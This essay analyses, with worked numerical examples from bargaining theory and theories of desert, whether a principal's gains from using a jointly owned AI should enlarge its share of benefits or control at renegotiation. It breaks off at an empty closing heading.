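# Whether Power Gained from a Shared AI Should Enlarge a Principal's Share

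## The bargain over a shared AI and why it is reopened

A shared AI is an AI system that several principals (the people, companies or states it acts for) build together and bind to serve all of them on agreed terms. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes the general case, in which two or more principals are considering building or otherwise obtaining one agent, such as a robot, a corporation or a web-based AI system, and want to know how much it will prioritize each one's interests. Governments could face the same problem on a large scale. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), a work-in-progress research note, sketches a project in which a coalition of countries develops AGI (AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can) under interim terms that its members later renegotiate.

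A principal's share is what it gets under such an agreement, and it consists of benefits and a say. The benefits are whatever value the principal gets from the AI's work, such as money, computing time or new medicines. Its say is its weight in deciding what the AI aims at, which can take the form of votes, a veto, or a weighting that the builders write into the system's objective.

A principal's fallback is what it would get if the parties reached no agreement, and the list of everyone's fallbacks is the disagreement point. The term comes from bargaining theory, which the mathematician John Nash formalized in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) illustrates it with two people, Claudia and Laura, who can divide a bottle of wine in any proportion but will fight if their claims add up to more than the bottle. Going without wine scores 0 for either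 of them, while a fight, which is the disagreement point in this example, scores −1 for both. A fallback is therefore what a breakdown would actually bring, which need not be zero or what the party had before talks began. If a breakdown would hurt one party less than the other, that party has a threat advantage, because it can hold out for better terms at less risk to itself.

### A and B

Suppose two states (or companies), A and B, own an AI whose work is worth 100 units a year. At the start, each would have 20 units a year without a deal, so the disagreement point is (20, 20), with A's fallback first, and working together creates a surplus of 60. Nothing relevant distinguishes A from B, so they split the 100 units equally, and each gets 30 more than it would alone.

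Five years later, A could get 50 units a year alone. B could still get only 20, and the AI's joint work is still worth 100. The fallbacks now total 70, so cooperation adds 30, down from 60. Under the old split, A receives only what it could get alone, while B receives 30 more than it could get alone. Because B collects everything that cooperation still adds, A will want to renegotiate.

The joint total has not grown, so A cannot ask for more on the ground that it has made the common project more productive. B's fallback has not fallen either. A has gained only the ability to do well elsewhere, not the power to make B worse off than B would be on its own.

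Where A's extra 30 units came from is a matter of stipulation:

| Source of A's gain | Units a year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Growth unconnected with the AI | 6 | A would have grown this much if nobody had built the system. |
| Effort | 12 | A worked hard at using the AI, retraining staff and reorganizing offices around it. |
| A gamble | 6 | Both parties had the offer of a risky venture with the AI. Only A took it, and it paid off. |
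| Fit | 6 | A's industries happened to suit what the AI does well. |

No statistician could produce this account for a real economy, because the causes multiply one another. Effort produces larger gains where the industries suit the tool, and a gamble tends to produce larger gains for a party that has prepared for it. Any division of the result among these causes is therefore partly arbitrary. The example stipulates the figures so that a disagreement about principle does not turn into one about measurement.

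On these figures, 24 of the 30 units would not exist without the AI, which B half owns. This does not prove that B has a claim on them, since A might reply that B was owed only the 50 units it received in each of those years.

### How the agreement comes to be open

If A and B had agreed to divide everything equally forever, and the agreement held, A's growth would not change their shares. For states, the starting point is the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), under which a treaty in force binds its parties and they must perform it in good faith. They may amend it by agreement, and may end it as its provisions allow or at any time if all of them consent. If a treaty has no clause on ending or leaving it, a party generally has no right to withdraw unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies that right.

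A might plead that circumstances have changed. Under the Convention that plea succeeds only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. A would struggle with the last condition, since its duties under an equal split are what they were on the first day. It would probably struggle with the foresight condition too: people who build a powerful AI expect it to make its users stronger. (Companies and private persons would have to look to contract law, which differs from country to country.)

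So a party that has simply grown stronger usually needs a better reason to reopen the terms, and the most common reason is that the terms have expired. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' treaty records. Koremenos (2019) reports in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that the parties had designed more than half of them to last a limited time. Parties tend to set such limits when unpredictable events may change what each side gains or loses by cooperating. An earlier paper, *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001), models the reasoning. States are unsure at the outset how an agreement will divide its gains, so they leave room to renegotiate once they have learned this by living under it.

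The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 is an example of this. It set export quotas to raise and stabilize the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia, then dominant, wanted to lock in their quotas, while many African producers whose output was growing fast wanted flexible terms. Limiting the agreement's duration and renegotiating at the end gave both groups a reason to sign, and Koremenos argues that the fight over quotas would otherwise have been intractable. Later rounds changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share of the total fell from 39.2% to 30.8% over that period.

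The logic of the African producers' position applies more generally. According to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, a state that expects to become more powerful gives something up when it accepts provisions that make it harder to leave. If A had foreseen its rise, it would have pressed for a short term, and if B had foreseen it too, B would have wanted a long one. So the parties bargain at the start over when they must bargain again, and one of them may have made concessions elsewhere to get the date it wanted.

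A review clause, by contrast, can open talks while the old terms still bind. The United States, Mexico and Canada have a trade pact with such a clause (CUSMA in Canada, USMCA in the United States). After US officials chose in July 2026 not to extend it, Van Dyk (2026) reported in *U.S. declines CUSMA renewal, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’* that the pact would go into annual reviews. It stays in effect until 2036, or longer if the three countries agree to extend it, according to CBS News' *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico*. The partners may therefore spend up to ten years arguing about new terms while the existing ones apply.

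Parties can also reopen a deal at any time if they all agree to, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when they amended their partnership in April 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from reselling them on its cloud. Under the new terms published by OpenAI (2026), Microsoft keeps a license to the company's models and products through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, but with a cap on the total. This commercial contract falls some way short of a shared AI in the full sense, but it shows that each company had to gain something from the change to consent to it.

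We assume that one of these routes has properly reopened the agreement between A and B, so A breaks no promise by asking for new terms.

### What should count

The question is then which of A's 30 new units, if any, should count when the two bargain again. Counting a unit means including it in the fallback from which the new bargain measures A's gain. The disagreement point used in a renegotiation is its baseline, which need not be the current disagreement point. If none of the 30 units counts, the baseline is still (20, 20). If all of them count, it is (50, 20). Counting only the growth that A would have had anyway gives (26, 20), and also counting the growth from effort gives (38, 20). A bargaining formula can turn any of these baselines into a split, but someone has to choose the baseline first.

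Whether anyone can hold A to the old terms depends on law and enforcement, and is a separate question from whether A has a fair claim to a larger share. A might have a good claim to a larger share and still owe B three more years of equal division because it signed an agreement to that effect. It is also possible that no clause or court could stop A from leaving, even though A has no fair claim to more than before.

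Whether A will get more is also a separate question, one that calls for a prediction. If A is free to leave the partnership, it will not settle for less than 50, and B will not settle for less than 20, so a voluntary deal leaves A with between 50 and 80. The exact split may depend on patience, skill, and which of them could better withstand a year without a deal. B could use a sound forecast that A will get 70 to prepare for that outcome, but not to judge whether it had been wronged.

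The forecast does bear on fairness in one way, because it affects whether the parties can put a fair division into practice. The old equal split gives A exactly its fallback, so a verdict that none of the gain counts is just barely workable here. If A could get 55 alone, A would lose 5 a year by staying under the same verdict, and B would need a binding contract or A's goodwill to keep A in the arrangement.

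### Why benefits and say need separate answers

The 100 units measure only benefits. A principal's share of the benefits need not match its share of control over what the AI is for. Under the Forethought proposal, companies could buy equity in the project and draw profits from it but would have no votes. Countries would have votes in proportion to their equity, of which the United States would hold 52%. That would be enough to carry every ordinary decision, which would need a simple majority, but not to set the AI's fundamental aims, which would need two-thirds. The coffee agreement tied benefits to votes by basing a country's voting weight on its export quota, so Brazil lost voting weight when its quota shrank.

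Say over the AI is also harder to divide than benefits. A and B can transfer one unit of benefits between them without changing anything else. But if they have equal numbers of votes under majority rule, each can block the other, and one extra vote for A removes B's veto entirely. Smaller adjustments are possible, such as changing the weights in the AI's objective by a few percent or requiring joint consent for a short list of decisions, but the parties would have to design them.

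Conceding units and conceding control over the AI's aims also have different effects over time. If B agrees to let A have 60 units instead of 50, B loses a known 10 units a year. If B gives up control over the AI's aims, A could direct the system toward work that suits A's own industries, and A's fallback might be well above 50 by the next renegotiation. The 6 units from fit in the example are accidental, but with enough say over the AI's aims, A could produce another 6 deliberately.

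A reason to give a principal more of what the AI produces is not always a reason to give it more control over the AI, or the reverse. A's hard work with the AI may be a good reason for A to keep more of what that work produces, but no reason for A to decide what the system does in matters that affect B's security. A may also have learned more than B about directing the system well, which is some reason to give A more influence over it but hardly a reason to pay A more.

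Principals can trade benefits for votes, so looking at benefits alone can mislead. A could keep the 50/50 division of benefits and take its entire advantage in votes.

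## How a better fallback turns into a larger share

A voluntary deal can leave A with anything from 50 to 80 of the 100 units. Economists have proposed several rules for picking one division from such a range. Each rule takes the set of payoffs the parties could reach together and the disagreement point, and returns a deal. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a survey by Kıbrıs (2008), distinguishes two ways to read the result of the same calculation, as a forecast of where rational bargainers will settle or as a recommendation of the kind an arbitrator might make.

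In the formulas below, x and y are what A and B receive, and a and b are their fallbacks.

### Three bargaining rules

The oldest of the three main rules comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). It selects the deal with the largest product of gains, (x − a)(y − b), where a gain is what a party gets beyond its fallback. Multiplying the gains favors even divisions. If the gains total 30, splitting them 15 and 15 gives a product of 225, while splitting them 25 and 5 gives only 125.

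Nash did not choose the product because it looked fair. He started from general conditions on a reasonable bargain and proved that only this rule satisfies them. Kıbrıs lists four:

1. No other available deal is better for one party without being worse for the other.
2. If the parties' positions are mirror images of each other, they receive equal payoffs.
3. Changing the units of one party's payoff does not change the deal.
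4. If some deals that the parties would not have chosen become unavailable, the deal they did choose stands.

The proof starts by setting both fallbacks to zero and choosing units so that the deal with the largest product is worth 1 to each party, as the third condition allows. No available deal can then have payoffs that total more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All the available deals therefore lie within a larger, symmetrical set bounded by the line x + y = 2. The first two conditions select (1, 1) from the larger set, and by the fourth condition, (1, 1) is still the solution when the extra deals are removed.

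The fourth condition is controversial, since a deal that nobody chooses may still affect what a party could reasonably hope for. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, put those hopes into the formula. Let x\* be the most that A could get without pushing B below its fallback, and y\* the most that B could get without pushing A below its own. Their rule gives both parties the same fraction of their greatest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as it can be:

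(x − a)/(x\* − a) = (y − b)/(y\* − b)

They replace Nash's fourth condition with a different requirement: if new deals become possible and the most B could get stays the same, A must not end up worse off. Nash's rule can break this requirement.

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to groups that must share one AI model. In one example, a model predicts the incomes of workers in North Dakota from their ages. Compared with guessing the average, the model could improve predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Equal absolute improvements would have given the white group nearly all the improvement possible for it while serving the non-white group poorly. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gave each group 57% of its possible improvement.

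The egalitarian rule, from *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977), requires that both parties make the same absolute gain, x − a = y − b, and that this gain be as large as they can make it. The idea is that neither party should profit more from cooperating than the other.

This rule violates Nash's third condition because it compares A's gains with B's on a common scale. Kıbrıs illustrates this with a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the Union wants low and the candidate wants high. When the two sides' payoffs are mirror images, all three rules give a tariff of one half. If the Union's payoffs are then measured in units half the size, the numbers double, but the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still give one half. The egalitarian rule gives two thirds, because the Union now appears to gain twice as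 much. A and B can use money as a common scale for benefits, but influence over the AI's aims has no obvious unit, so the egalitarian rule is hard to apply to it.

### Dividing the 100 units

When the total is fixed, the three rules give the same split. The most either party could gain is the whole surplus, 100 − a − b, so if both get the same fraction of their greatest possible gain, their gains are equal. The product of their gains is also largest when the gains are equal, because their sum is fixed. Nash likewise concluded that bargainers who can pay each other money make equal profits.

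So A receives its fallback plus half the surplus, which simplifies to:

A's share = 50 + (a − b)/2

With the original fallbacks of (20, 20), A gets 50. If A's fallback rises to 50 and B's stays at 20, A gets 65 and B gets 35. A's share rises by 15, half the increase in its fallback. B loses 15 units a year, although its own fallback is still 20.

The one-half comes from treating the parties as equally good bargainers. A weighted version of Nash's rule drops this assumption and gives A a fraction p of the surplus. If A is the tougher or more patient negotiator and p is two thirds, A gets 60 at the start and 70 after its growth. The better fallback adds only 10 because it shrinks a surplus that A was already taking most of.

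### When the parties value things differently

Dividing the 100 units is a special case, because every unit that B gives up is worth one unit to A. Suppose instead that A and B are dividing a year's computing time on the shared AI. A's payoff is x, the fraction of the time it receives. B's payoff is √(1 − x), the square root of the remaining fraction, so each extra hour adds less to B's payoff because B does its most valuable work first. On a graph, the best available pairs of payoffs (the frontier) now form a curve instead of a straight line.

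With both fallbacks at zero, this has the same form as one of Kıbrıs's tariff examples, and the rules no longer all agree. Raising A's fallback to 0.3 and leaving B's at zero gives the following results:

| Rule | A's x with a fallback of 0 | A's x with a fallback of 0.3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.767 | 0.100 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.733 | 0.115 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.775 | 0.157 |

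Under Nash's rule, the product (x − a)√(1 − x) is largest at x = (2 + a)/3, so A's share rises by a third of any improvement in its fallback. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A could still get all the computing time, but B's highest possible payoff drops from 1 to about 0.837 because B can no longer push A below 0.3. The egalitarian rule responds most strongly. A's better fallback reduces A's gain from the deal, so the rule moves computing time from B to A until their gains are equal again. B's payoff falls by slightly less than A's rises (0.143 against 0.157), so A's share must rise by more than half of the 0.3 improvement in its fallback.

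All three rules give A more, and this does not depend on the particular curve. William Thomson's *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) shows that under the best-known rules, a party's payoff rises when its fallback improves and nothing else changes.

With more than two principals, it is less clear who loses when one principal's fallback improves. If three of them divide a fixed total and A's fallback rises by 30, A's share rises by 20 and the other two lose 10 each. On a curved frontier, however, a third principal can gain from A's better fallback under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (Bossert, 1994) shows that under the egalitarian rule, the others always share the loss equally.

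Some rules don't depend on fallbacks. The utilitarian rule picks the deal with the largest sum of payoffs, and in the computing example it gives A 0.75 whether A's fallback is 0 or 0.3. But if A could get 0.8 alone, the rule would still give A 0.75, and A would leave. The rule also can't determine how to divide the 100 units, since every division has the same sum.

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, defends a modified version that rescales payoffs before adding them, so that each party's fallback counts as 0 and its best possible result as 1. Peitler objects to the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules because, when two parties claim one indivisible item, they recommend a coin toss over giving the item to either party, a preference that no arbitrator who maximizes expected utility could have. But the rescaling makes the outcome depend on fallbacks again. When A's fallback rises from 0 to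 0.3, its x rises from 0.75 to 0.825.

### Options that a party would not use

The analysis so far puts A's 50 directly into the disagreement point. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argue that economists have often been naive in treating outside options this way. They analyze the bargaining process and find that an outside option has no effect on the deal unless the party would take it. Economists call this the outside option principle.

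The usual setting is Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which two parties take turns proposing a division until one of them accepts, and both lose from delay. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains the principle with the sale of a house. The seller would accept anything above £50,000, the buyer would pay up to £70,000, and they are equally impatient, so they settle on £60,000. Now another buyer makes the seller a fixed offer of £59,000. The price stays at £60,000, because the seller would lose money by carrying out a threat to take the other offer, and the first buyer knows this. If the rival offer is £62,000, the first buyer has to match it but has no reason to go more than a penny higher.

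Suppose that A and B would each settle for 50 if neither had an outside option. Giving A an outside option worth 50 changes nothing for A. An option worth 60 gives A 60, whereas the formula from two sections earlier would have given it 70. Binmore and colleagues compared the two approaches in an experiment, and the outside option prediction performed well against the conventional one.

Both results can be right because they make different assumptions about a breakdown. Kıbrıs reports that as the players in Rubinstein's model become very patient, their agreement approaches the one that Nash's rule selects. Nash's formula should use the payoffs the parties receive while they are still bargaining, or would receive if an accident ended the talks. Muthoo calls the payoff during bargaining an inside option, which in the house example is the seller's enjoyment of living there until she sells. Even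 a small inside option improves a party's terms, whereas an outside option, which the party gets only by walking away for good, sets a minimum and otherwise has no effect.

A's share therefore depends on when it would start to receive its 50. If A can run its own system throughout a deadlock while B gets only 20, the 50 belongs in the formula and A can expect 65. If A would get 50 only after leaving permanently, and a deadlock would hurt the two equally in the meantime, A can expect no more than 50.

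A review clause like the one in the North American trade pact changes the bargaining again, because the old terms continue while the parties argue. If those terms were an equal split, B would collect its 50 every year of the deadlock and have no reason to hurry. A could improve its share only if it could get more than 50 by leaving.

The principle also assumes that the outside option has a fixed value, which is doubtful if A's alternative is a partnership it has yet to negotiate with another state. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea (2025) study a seller who can bargain with either of two buyers. If the good is worth 100 to one buyer and 60 to the other, the principle predicts a price of 60. They prove that patient bargainers who react to what happened in earlier rounds could settle on any price from 50 to 100.

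The price can fall below 60 when everyone expects the seller to go back to whichever buyer just turned her down, because the buyers then hardly compete. It can rise above 60 when the high-value buyer fears that refusing will lead the seller into a long, fruitless negotiation with the other buyer. Abreu and Manea show that ruling out extreme forms of both patterns restores the prediction of 60.

*On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* models a situation closer to A's. A worker with a better outside offer renegotiates his wage with his current employer, and can quit whenever either side rejects a proposal. If both are patient enough, they may settle on any wage between the outside offer and the whole net surplus. For A with an option worth 60, that would mean anything from 60 to 80. The principle therefore gives a fairly precise prediction when a party already has a firm offer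 and can use it only in certain ways, and a much less precise one otherwise.

### What each party keeps after a break-up

A's and B's fallbacks depend on what each could take with it if the partnership ended. Muthoo makes a similar point about marriage, where each spouse's outside option is what they could expect after a divorce. Governments that create jobs for married women or improve their education also strengthen their bargaining position at home, even if they never take the jobs or separate from their husbands.

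With a shared AI, the main question is probably who keeps a working copy. The earlier figures make sense if A would keep one and B would not. The next table applies the fixed-total formula to that arrangement and to three others:

| Break-up rule | Fallbacks (A, B) | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A keeps a copy. | (50, 20) | 65 | 35 |
| Both keep a copy, which is worth an extra 20 to B. | (50, 40) | 55 | 45 |
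| Neither keeps a copy, and A loses the 24 units that it gained through the AI. | (26, 20) | 53 | 47 |
| Only A keeps a copy, and it pays B 15 units a year. | (35, 35) | 50 | 50 |

If B gets a copy too, A's share drops by 10, even though A is just as capable alone as before. A clause about a break-up can move 10 or 15 units a year from one party to the other even if they never separate. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models through 2032 may work this way, if it would survive a falling-out between the companies.

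Giving both sides a copy has a cost, however. The fallbacks then total 90, so the partnership adds only 10 units a year, and a modest further improvement in either side's prospects would make separation the better choice for both. Muthoo gives the same warning about spouses who both work on their prospects outside the marriage. (If the outside option principle applies, B's copy makes no difference, because B would not leave a share of 50 for a fallback of 40.)

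This weakens an argument A might make, that its 65 units simply reflect how strong it has become. They reflect its strength under one break-up rule, which the parties may have written in a hurry years earlier or never written at all.

### When this year's share becomes the next fallback

If the agreement is renewed every few years, a larger share now can give A a better fallback next time, since A can spend the extra units on its own computers, staff and data. In an extreme case, A's fallback in each round equals its share from the previous round, while B's fallback stays at 20 and the total at 100. In the first round, A's fallback of 50 gives it 65. In the second, a fallback of 65 gives it 50 + (65 − 20)/2, or 72.5, and in the third it gets 76.25. Each round closes half of the remaining gap to 80, the level at which A's share would equal its fallback and stop growing. B's share falls from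 35 to 27.5 to 23.75 and approaches its fallback of 20.

A and B split the surplus equally in every round, but the surplus halves from 30 to 15 to 7.5 as A becomes able to do alone what it used to need B for.

The process depends on A's fallback rising while B's stays the same. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) discusses an axiom requiring that the deal stay the same when the disagreement point moves toward it. The fixed-total formula satisfies this axiom. If both fallbacks had risen halfway toward the shares of 65 and 35, to 57.5 and 27.5, A would still get 65 in the next round.

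The drift in A's share also depends on how completely A can turn benefits into independence. If A's fallback were 80% of its last share instead of all of it, its share would rise from 65 to 66 and level off at about 66.7. Under the outside option principle, A's share would not drift, because a fallback of 50 gives A 50, which gives it a fallback of 50 the next time. B has most to fear from a partner that can turn nearly everything it receives into its own capacity and use that capacity during a deadlock.

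### The choice of disagreement point

None of these formulas depends on how a party got its fallback. Kıbrıs notes that every rule in the survey treats two negotiations with the same possible payoffs and the same disagreement point as the same problem. This property, called welfarism, has drawn criticism. The three main rules would give A 65 whether its 30 new units had all come from hard work or all from luck.

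Some economists have tried to add more information to the theory. Chen and Maskin's *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments* (1999) considers problems whose solution may depend on more than the parties' utilities. Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator's *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem* (1977) lets the outcome depend on both the status quo and the threat point, which for A and B would be (50, 50) and (50, 20). This gives a class of possible solutions and no simple formula, so someone would still have to decide how much each point should matter. Han and colleagues also have to choose a starting point before they can measure anyone's improvement, and they suggest a natural default such as the average.

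An arbitrator could enter the fallbacks as (20, 20) and award A 50, or enter them as (50, 20) and award it 65. To defend either entry as fair, she would need a reason to count or ignore A's growth, and bargaining theory does not provide one.

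## Whether using the AI well earns a larger share

An arbitrator who wanted a reason to count A's growth would probably start with effort. Of the 30 units a year that A added to its fallback, 12 came from its hard work with the AI. Suppose B had the same access and did little with it. A could then argue as follows:

1. A worked hard at using the AI.
2. The work made A stronger, adding 12 units a year to what it could get alone.
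3. A therefore deserves the credit for those 12 units.
4. So B should agree to terms that reflect them.

The first two steps are stipulated in the example. The third depends on what makes a party deserving and on how much of the gain came from A's work rather than from the AI. The fourth holds only if there is a reason why B in particular should provide what A deserves.

### What A might deserve, and why

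A claim of desert connects a deserver, the thing deserved, and a desert basis, which is the fact about the deserver that makes them deserving. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, a student deserves a high grade because she did excellent work. On a widely held view, the basis must already exist, so nobody can deserve a reward now for work they will do later. Some philosophers also require that the deserver be responsible for the basis, although there are counterexamples. Diners who get sick from a restaurant's spoiled food seem to deserve compensation, even though they aren't responsible for their illness.

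A's effort meets both conditions. People readily say that groups deserve things, and even that a beautiful old city deserves to survive, so it may not be odd to say that a state or a company does. A bigger difficulty is that A's employees did the work. Their wages may already have given them whatever they deserved for it, and it is not obvious that A's treasury deserves a reward as well.

People can also disagree about the basis for a larger share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employee who works hard, produces a lot, is loyal and needs the money. Everyone may agree that he deserves a raise but disagree about which of these facts earns it. For A, the two plausible bases are effort and contribution, and they lead to different results.

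If effort is the basis for a larger share, the size of the result shouldn't matter. If B had worked just as hard in industries that did not suit the AI, B would deserve as much as A despite gaining nothing. The 12 units are then the wrong measure, since they record only what A's effort produced.

If shares are instead based on contribution, A's problem is that its retraining did not raise the joint total of 100. B might reasonably say that A worked for its own benefit and can keep whatever it makes on its own. A would have a much stronger case if its work had raised the total to 112.

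A could answer that B should compensate it for giving up a good alternative to stay in the partnership. But this argument rests on A's fallback rather than its effort, since A would give up the same 50 units if it had inherited its strength or found it by luck.

The 19th-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick described a more practical view of desert, on which a person "deserves" a reward when giving it would encourage similar services. Whether A deserves a larger share would then depend on what that share would encourage. Rewarding work that raises the joint total encourages more of it, but rewarding work that raises a fallback encourages each partner to prepare to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this account of desert because a useful reward can go to someone who doesn't deserve it, such as a hostage-taker who demands airtime on television. The effect on incentives is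 still a good reason for B to be wary.

Even if A deserves something, B may not owe it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a legitimate desert claim need not be directed at anyone or call for any action. For example, hardworking people may deserve good fortune without anyone having a duty to provide it. A claim can also be so slight that another consideration easily overrides it. So A may deserve to prosper from its retraining without B having a duty to make that happen.

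### What the rules led A to expect

Desert differs from entitlement, which depends on the rules in force. If a grandfather leaves his fortune to a cruel, rich grandchild and nothing to a kind, poor one, the cruel grandchild is entitled to the money, but the kind one may deserve it more. Some philosophers call the cruel grandchild's claim institutional desert and the kind one's pre-institutional desert.

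John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), denied that pre-institutional desert should decide how a society divides its income. He argued that nobody deserves to be born with more talent or into a more fortunate family, and that these advantages affect even how willing a person is to make an effort. He still held that when just institutions announce that they will reward certain conduct, people who act accordingly have a legitimate expectation of the reward. A firm that promises a bonus for finishing early owes it to the worker who does so, whatever made him industrious. Rawls was far from alone in giving desert a small role. *Punishing Expectations* cites the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's 1992 remark that none of the most prominent versions of philosophical liberalism gave desert a significant role at the level of basic principle.

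On this view, A's claim to a larger share depends on the first agreement. If it allowed each partner to build up its own strength with the AI and have that strength count at renewal, A has a good claim without any theory of desert. If it required an equal split at every renewal, A has no such claim. If it did not address the question, A could legitimately expect to keep what it earned over the five years, but not to get better terms afterward. A may have predicted that B would concede more under pressure, but that prediction is not a legitimate expectation because it did not come from the rules.

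This approach is limited because rules can be bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if people deserved whatever the existing rules assigned them, strong and healthy slaves would deserve to work without pay under slavery. Rawls avoids this result by requiring just institutions. But A and B are now writing the rule on whether growth counts, so they can't appeal to expectations under that rule to decide whether it is fair.

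In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected to Rawls's treatment of effort by arguing that if everything admirable about a person comes from outside causes, little remains of the autonomous choices that a liberal theory is supposed to respect. Other critics add that if a desert basis must itself be deserved, the demand never ends and nobody can deserve anything. This second objection seems right, since a runner can deserve a medal without deserving her legs. A may therefore deserve something for its effort, but the objection doesn't establish how much, or that B has a duty to provide it.

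### Dividing credit between the work and the AI

The amount is hard to determine because the 12 units required both A's work on the retraining and the AI. If either had been missing, the whole gain would have been lost. Crediting each with the amount that would be lost without it gives 24 units of credit for a gain of 12.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this double counting. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time, and credit each with whatever its arrival adds. Then average each contributor's credit over all the possible orders of arrival. Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions:

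- The credits add up to the total.
- Contributors who make the same difference in every combination get the same credit.
- A contributor who never adds anything gets nothing.
- If there are two separate projects, a contributor's credit for both together is the sum of its credits for each.

A's work and the AI can be added in either order. Whichever is added first contributes nothing and the second contributes 12, so each contributes 6 on average. A gets the 6 for its work. A and B each own half of the AI, so they each get 3 of the 6 for it, which brings A's total credit to 9 and B's to 3.

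B might object that this understates its role. A could use the AI only because B consented, so B's consent was as necessary as A's work. If the calculation has just two contributors, A (with its work and its half of the AI) and B (with its consent), each is indispensable and gets 6. A could reply by counting its own consent as a separate contribution. There are then three indispensable contributions, each worth 4. A supplies two of them, so A gets 8 and B gets 4.

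These choices affect the new terms. Suppose the arbitrator adds each party's credit to its original fallback of 20, leaves out the rest of A's growth, and splits the remaining surplus equally:

| How the arbitrator divides the 12 units | Credit to A | Credit to B | A's share of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it goes to A's work. | 12 | 0 | 56 |
| Half goes to the work and half to the AI's owners. | 9 | 3 | 53 |
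| A's work, A's consent and B's consent count equally. | 8 | 4 | 52 |
| A and B's consent count equally. | 6 | 6 | 50 |

In the last case A's hard work earns it no increase at all.

The 9/3 division is probably the best of these as a measure of desert. It credits B for helping to build the AI, which is a real contribution, but not for its power to block A by withholding consent. A can still dispute the 3 units by arguing that B's 50 units a year already compensate B for its half of the AI. B can reply that the 50 units were its return on the joint work and that A's private use was separate. The answer may depend on whether the first agreement let each partner use the AI for its own purposes free of charge.

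The division would also change if A had an alternative to the shared AI. If A could have gained 4 of the 12 units with a system available on the market, A's work would add 4 units when counted first and 12 when counted second, an average of 8. The shared AI would contribute the other 4, which A and B would split equally, leaving A with 10 and B with 2.

The Shapley value can't by itself distinguish deserved strength from any other kind. Applied to the whole partnership, it treats A and B as the contributors and 100 as the total. If A joins first, it adds the 50 it could get alone, and if it joins second, it raises the total from B's 20 to 100, adding 80. The average is 65, the same amount the standard bargaining formula gives A, and neither method considers how A grew stronger. To measure desert with the Shapley value, the arbitrator must first decide which contributions to include.

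### Whether earning more should mean deciding more

If A's effort does earn it a few more units, A might also ask for more say over the AI's aims. Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983), a work of political theory, gives a general reason to resist such a request. A society distributes many goods, such as money, political office and medical care, and on Walzer's view each has its own principle of distribution, which depends on what the good means to the people who share it. He accepts that one person may have much more money than another, and that someone else may hold a higher office. He thinks it is unjust for people to use success in one sphere to gain control of another, as when a rich man buys a judgeship. Under the alternative, which he calls complex equality, different people come out ahead in different spheres and no group comes out ahead in all of them.

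A's extra units would be like a business's profits, while having a say over the AI's aims is more like holding political office, since those decisions bind B too. If A's economic success gave it control over the AI's aims, that would be the kind of conversion Walzer opposed.

The argument depends on the partners treating the AI's benefits and a say over the AI as separate goods. Walzer was writing about citizens who share a culture. One criticism of his theory is that it seems to allow a caste hierarchy if people in that society understand wealth, office and knowledge as parts of a single hierarchy. A and B may be states with no common view of what votes over an AI are for. They may even have chosen to link votes to economic weight, as the members of the coffee agreement did. B would then need another argument, and a good one is that A might steer the AI toward strengthening A's own fallback.

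A would do better to argue that its good use of the AI shows competence to direct it than to appeal to its wealth. Competence is a proper qualification for office, so giving A more say on this ground would not convert wealth into power. This argument has some merit, since a partner that has spent five years learning where the system fails will probably give it better instructions.

But A has shown that it can use the AI to increase its own strength. Setting the AI's aims for both partners also means deciding how much B's interests should count, and A's record is no evidence that it would do this well. A surgeon's skill qualifies her to operate, but the patient still decides whether to have the operation. A is also less skilled than its record suggests, because half of the 24 units it gained through the AI came from a gamble that paid off and from industries that happened to fit.

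The argument from competence also concerns what A will do next, so it isn't really a claim about what A deserves. It would no longer favor A if B caught up, and it would favor an outside engineer who was better than either of them. At most, it supports giving A a larger role in running the system while A remains better at it. For instance, A could schedule the work and choose the technical methods, but any change to the AI's aims would still need B's consent.

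### How bargainers treat earned strength

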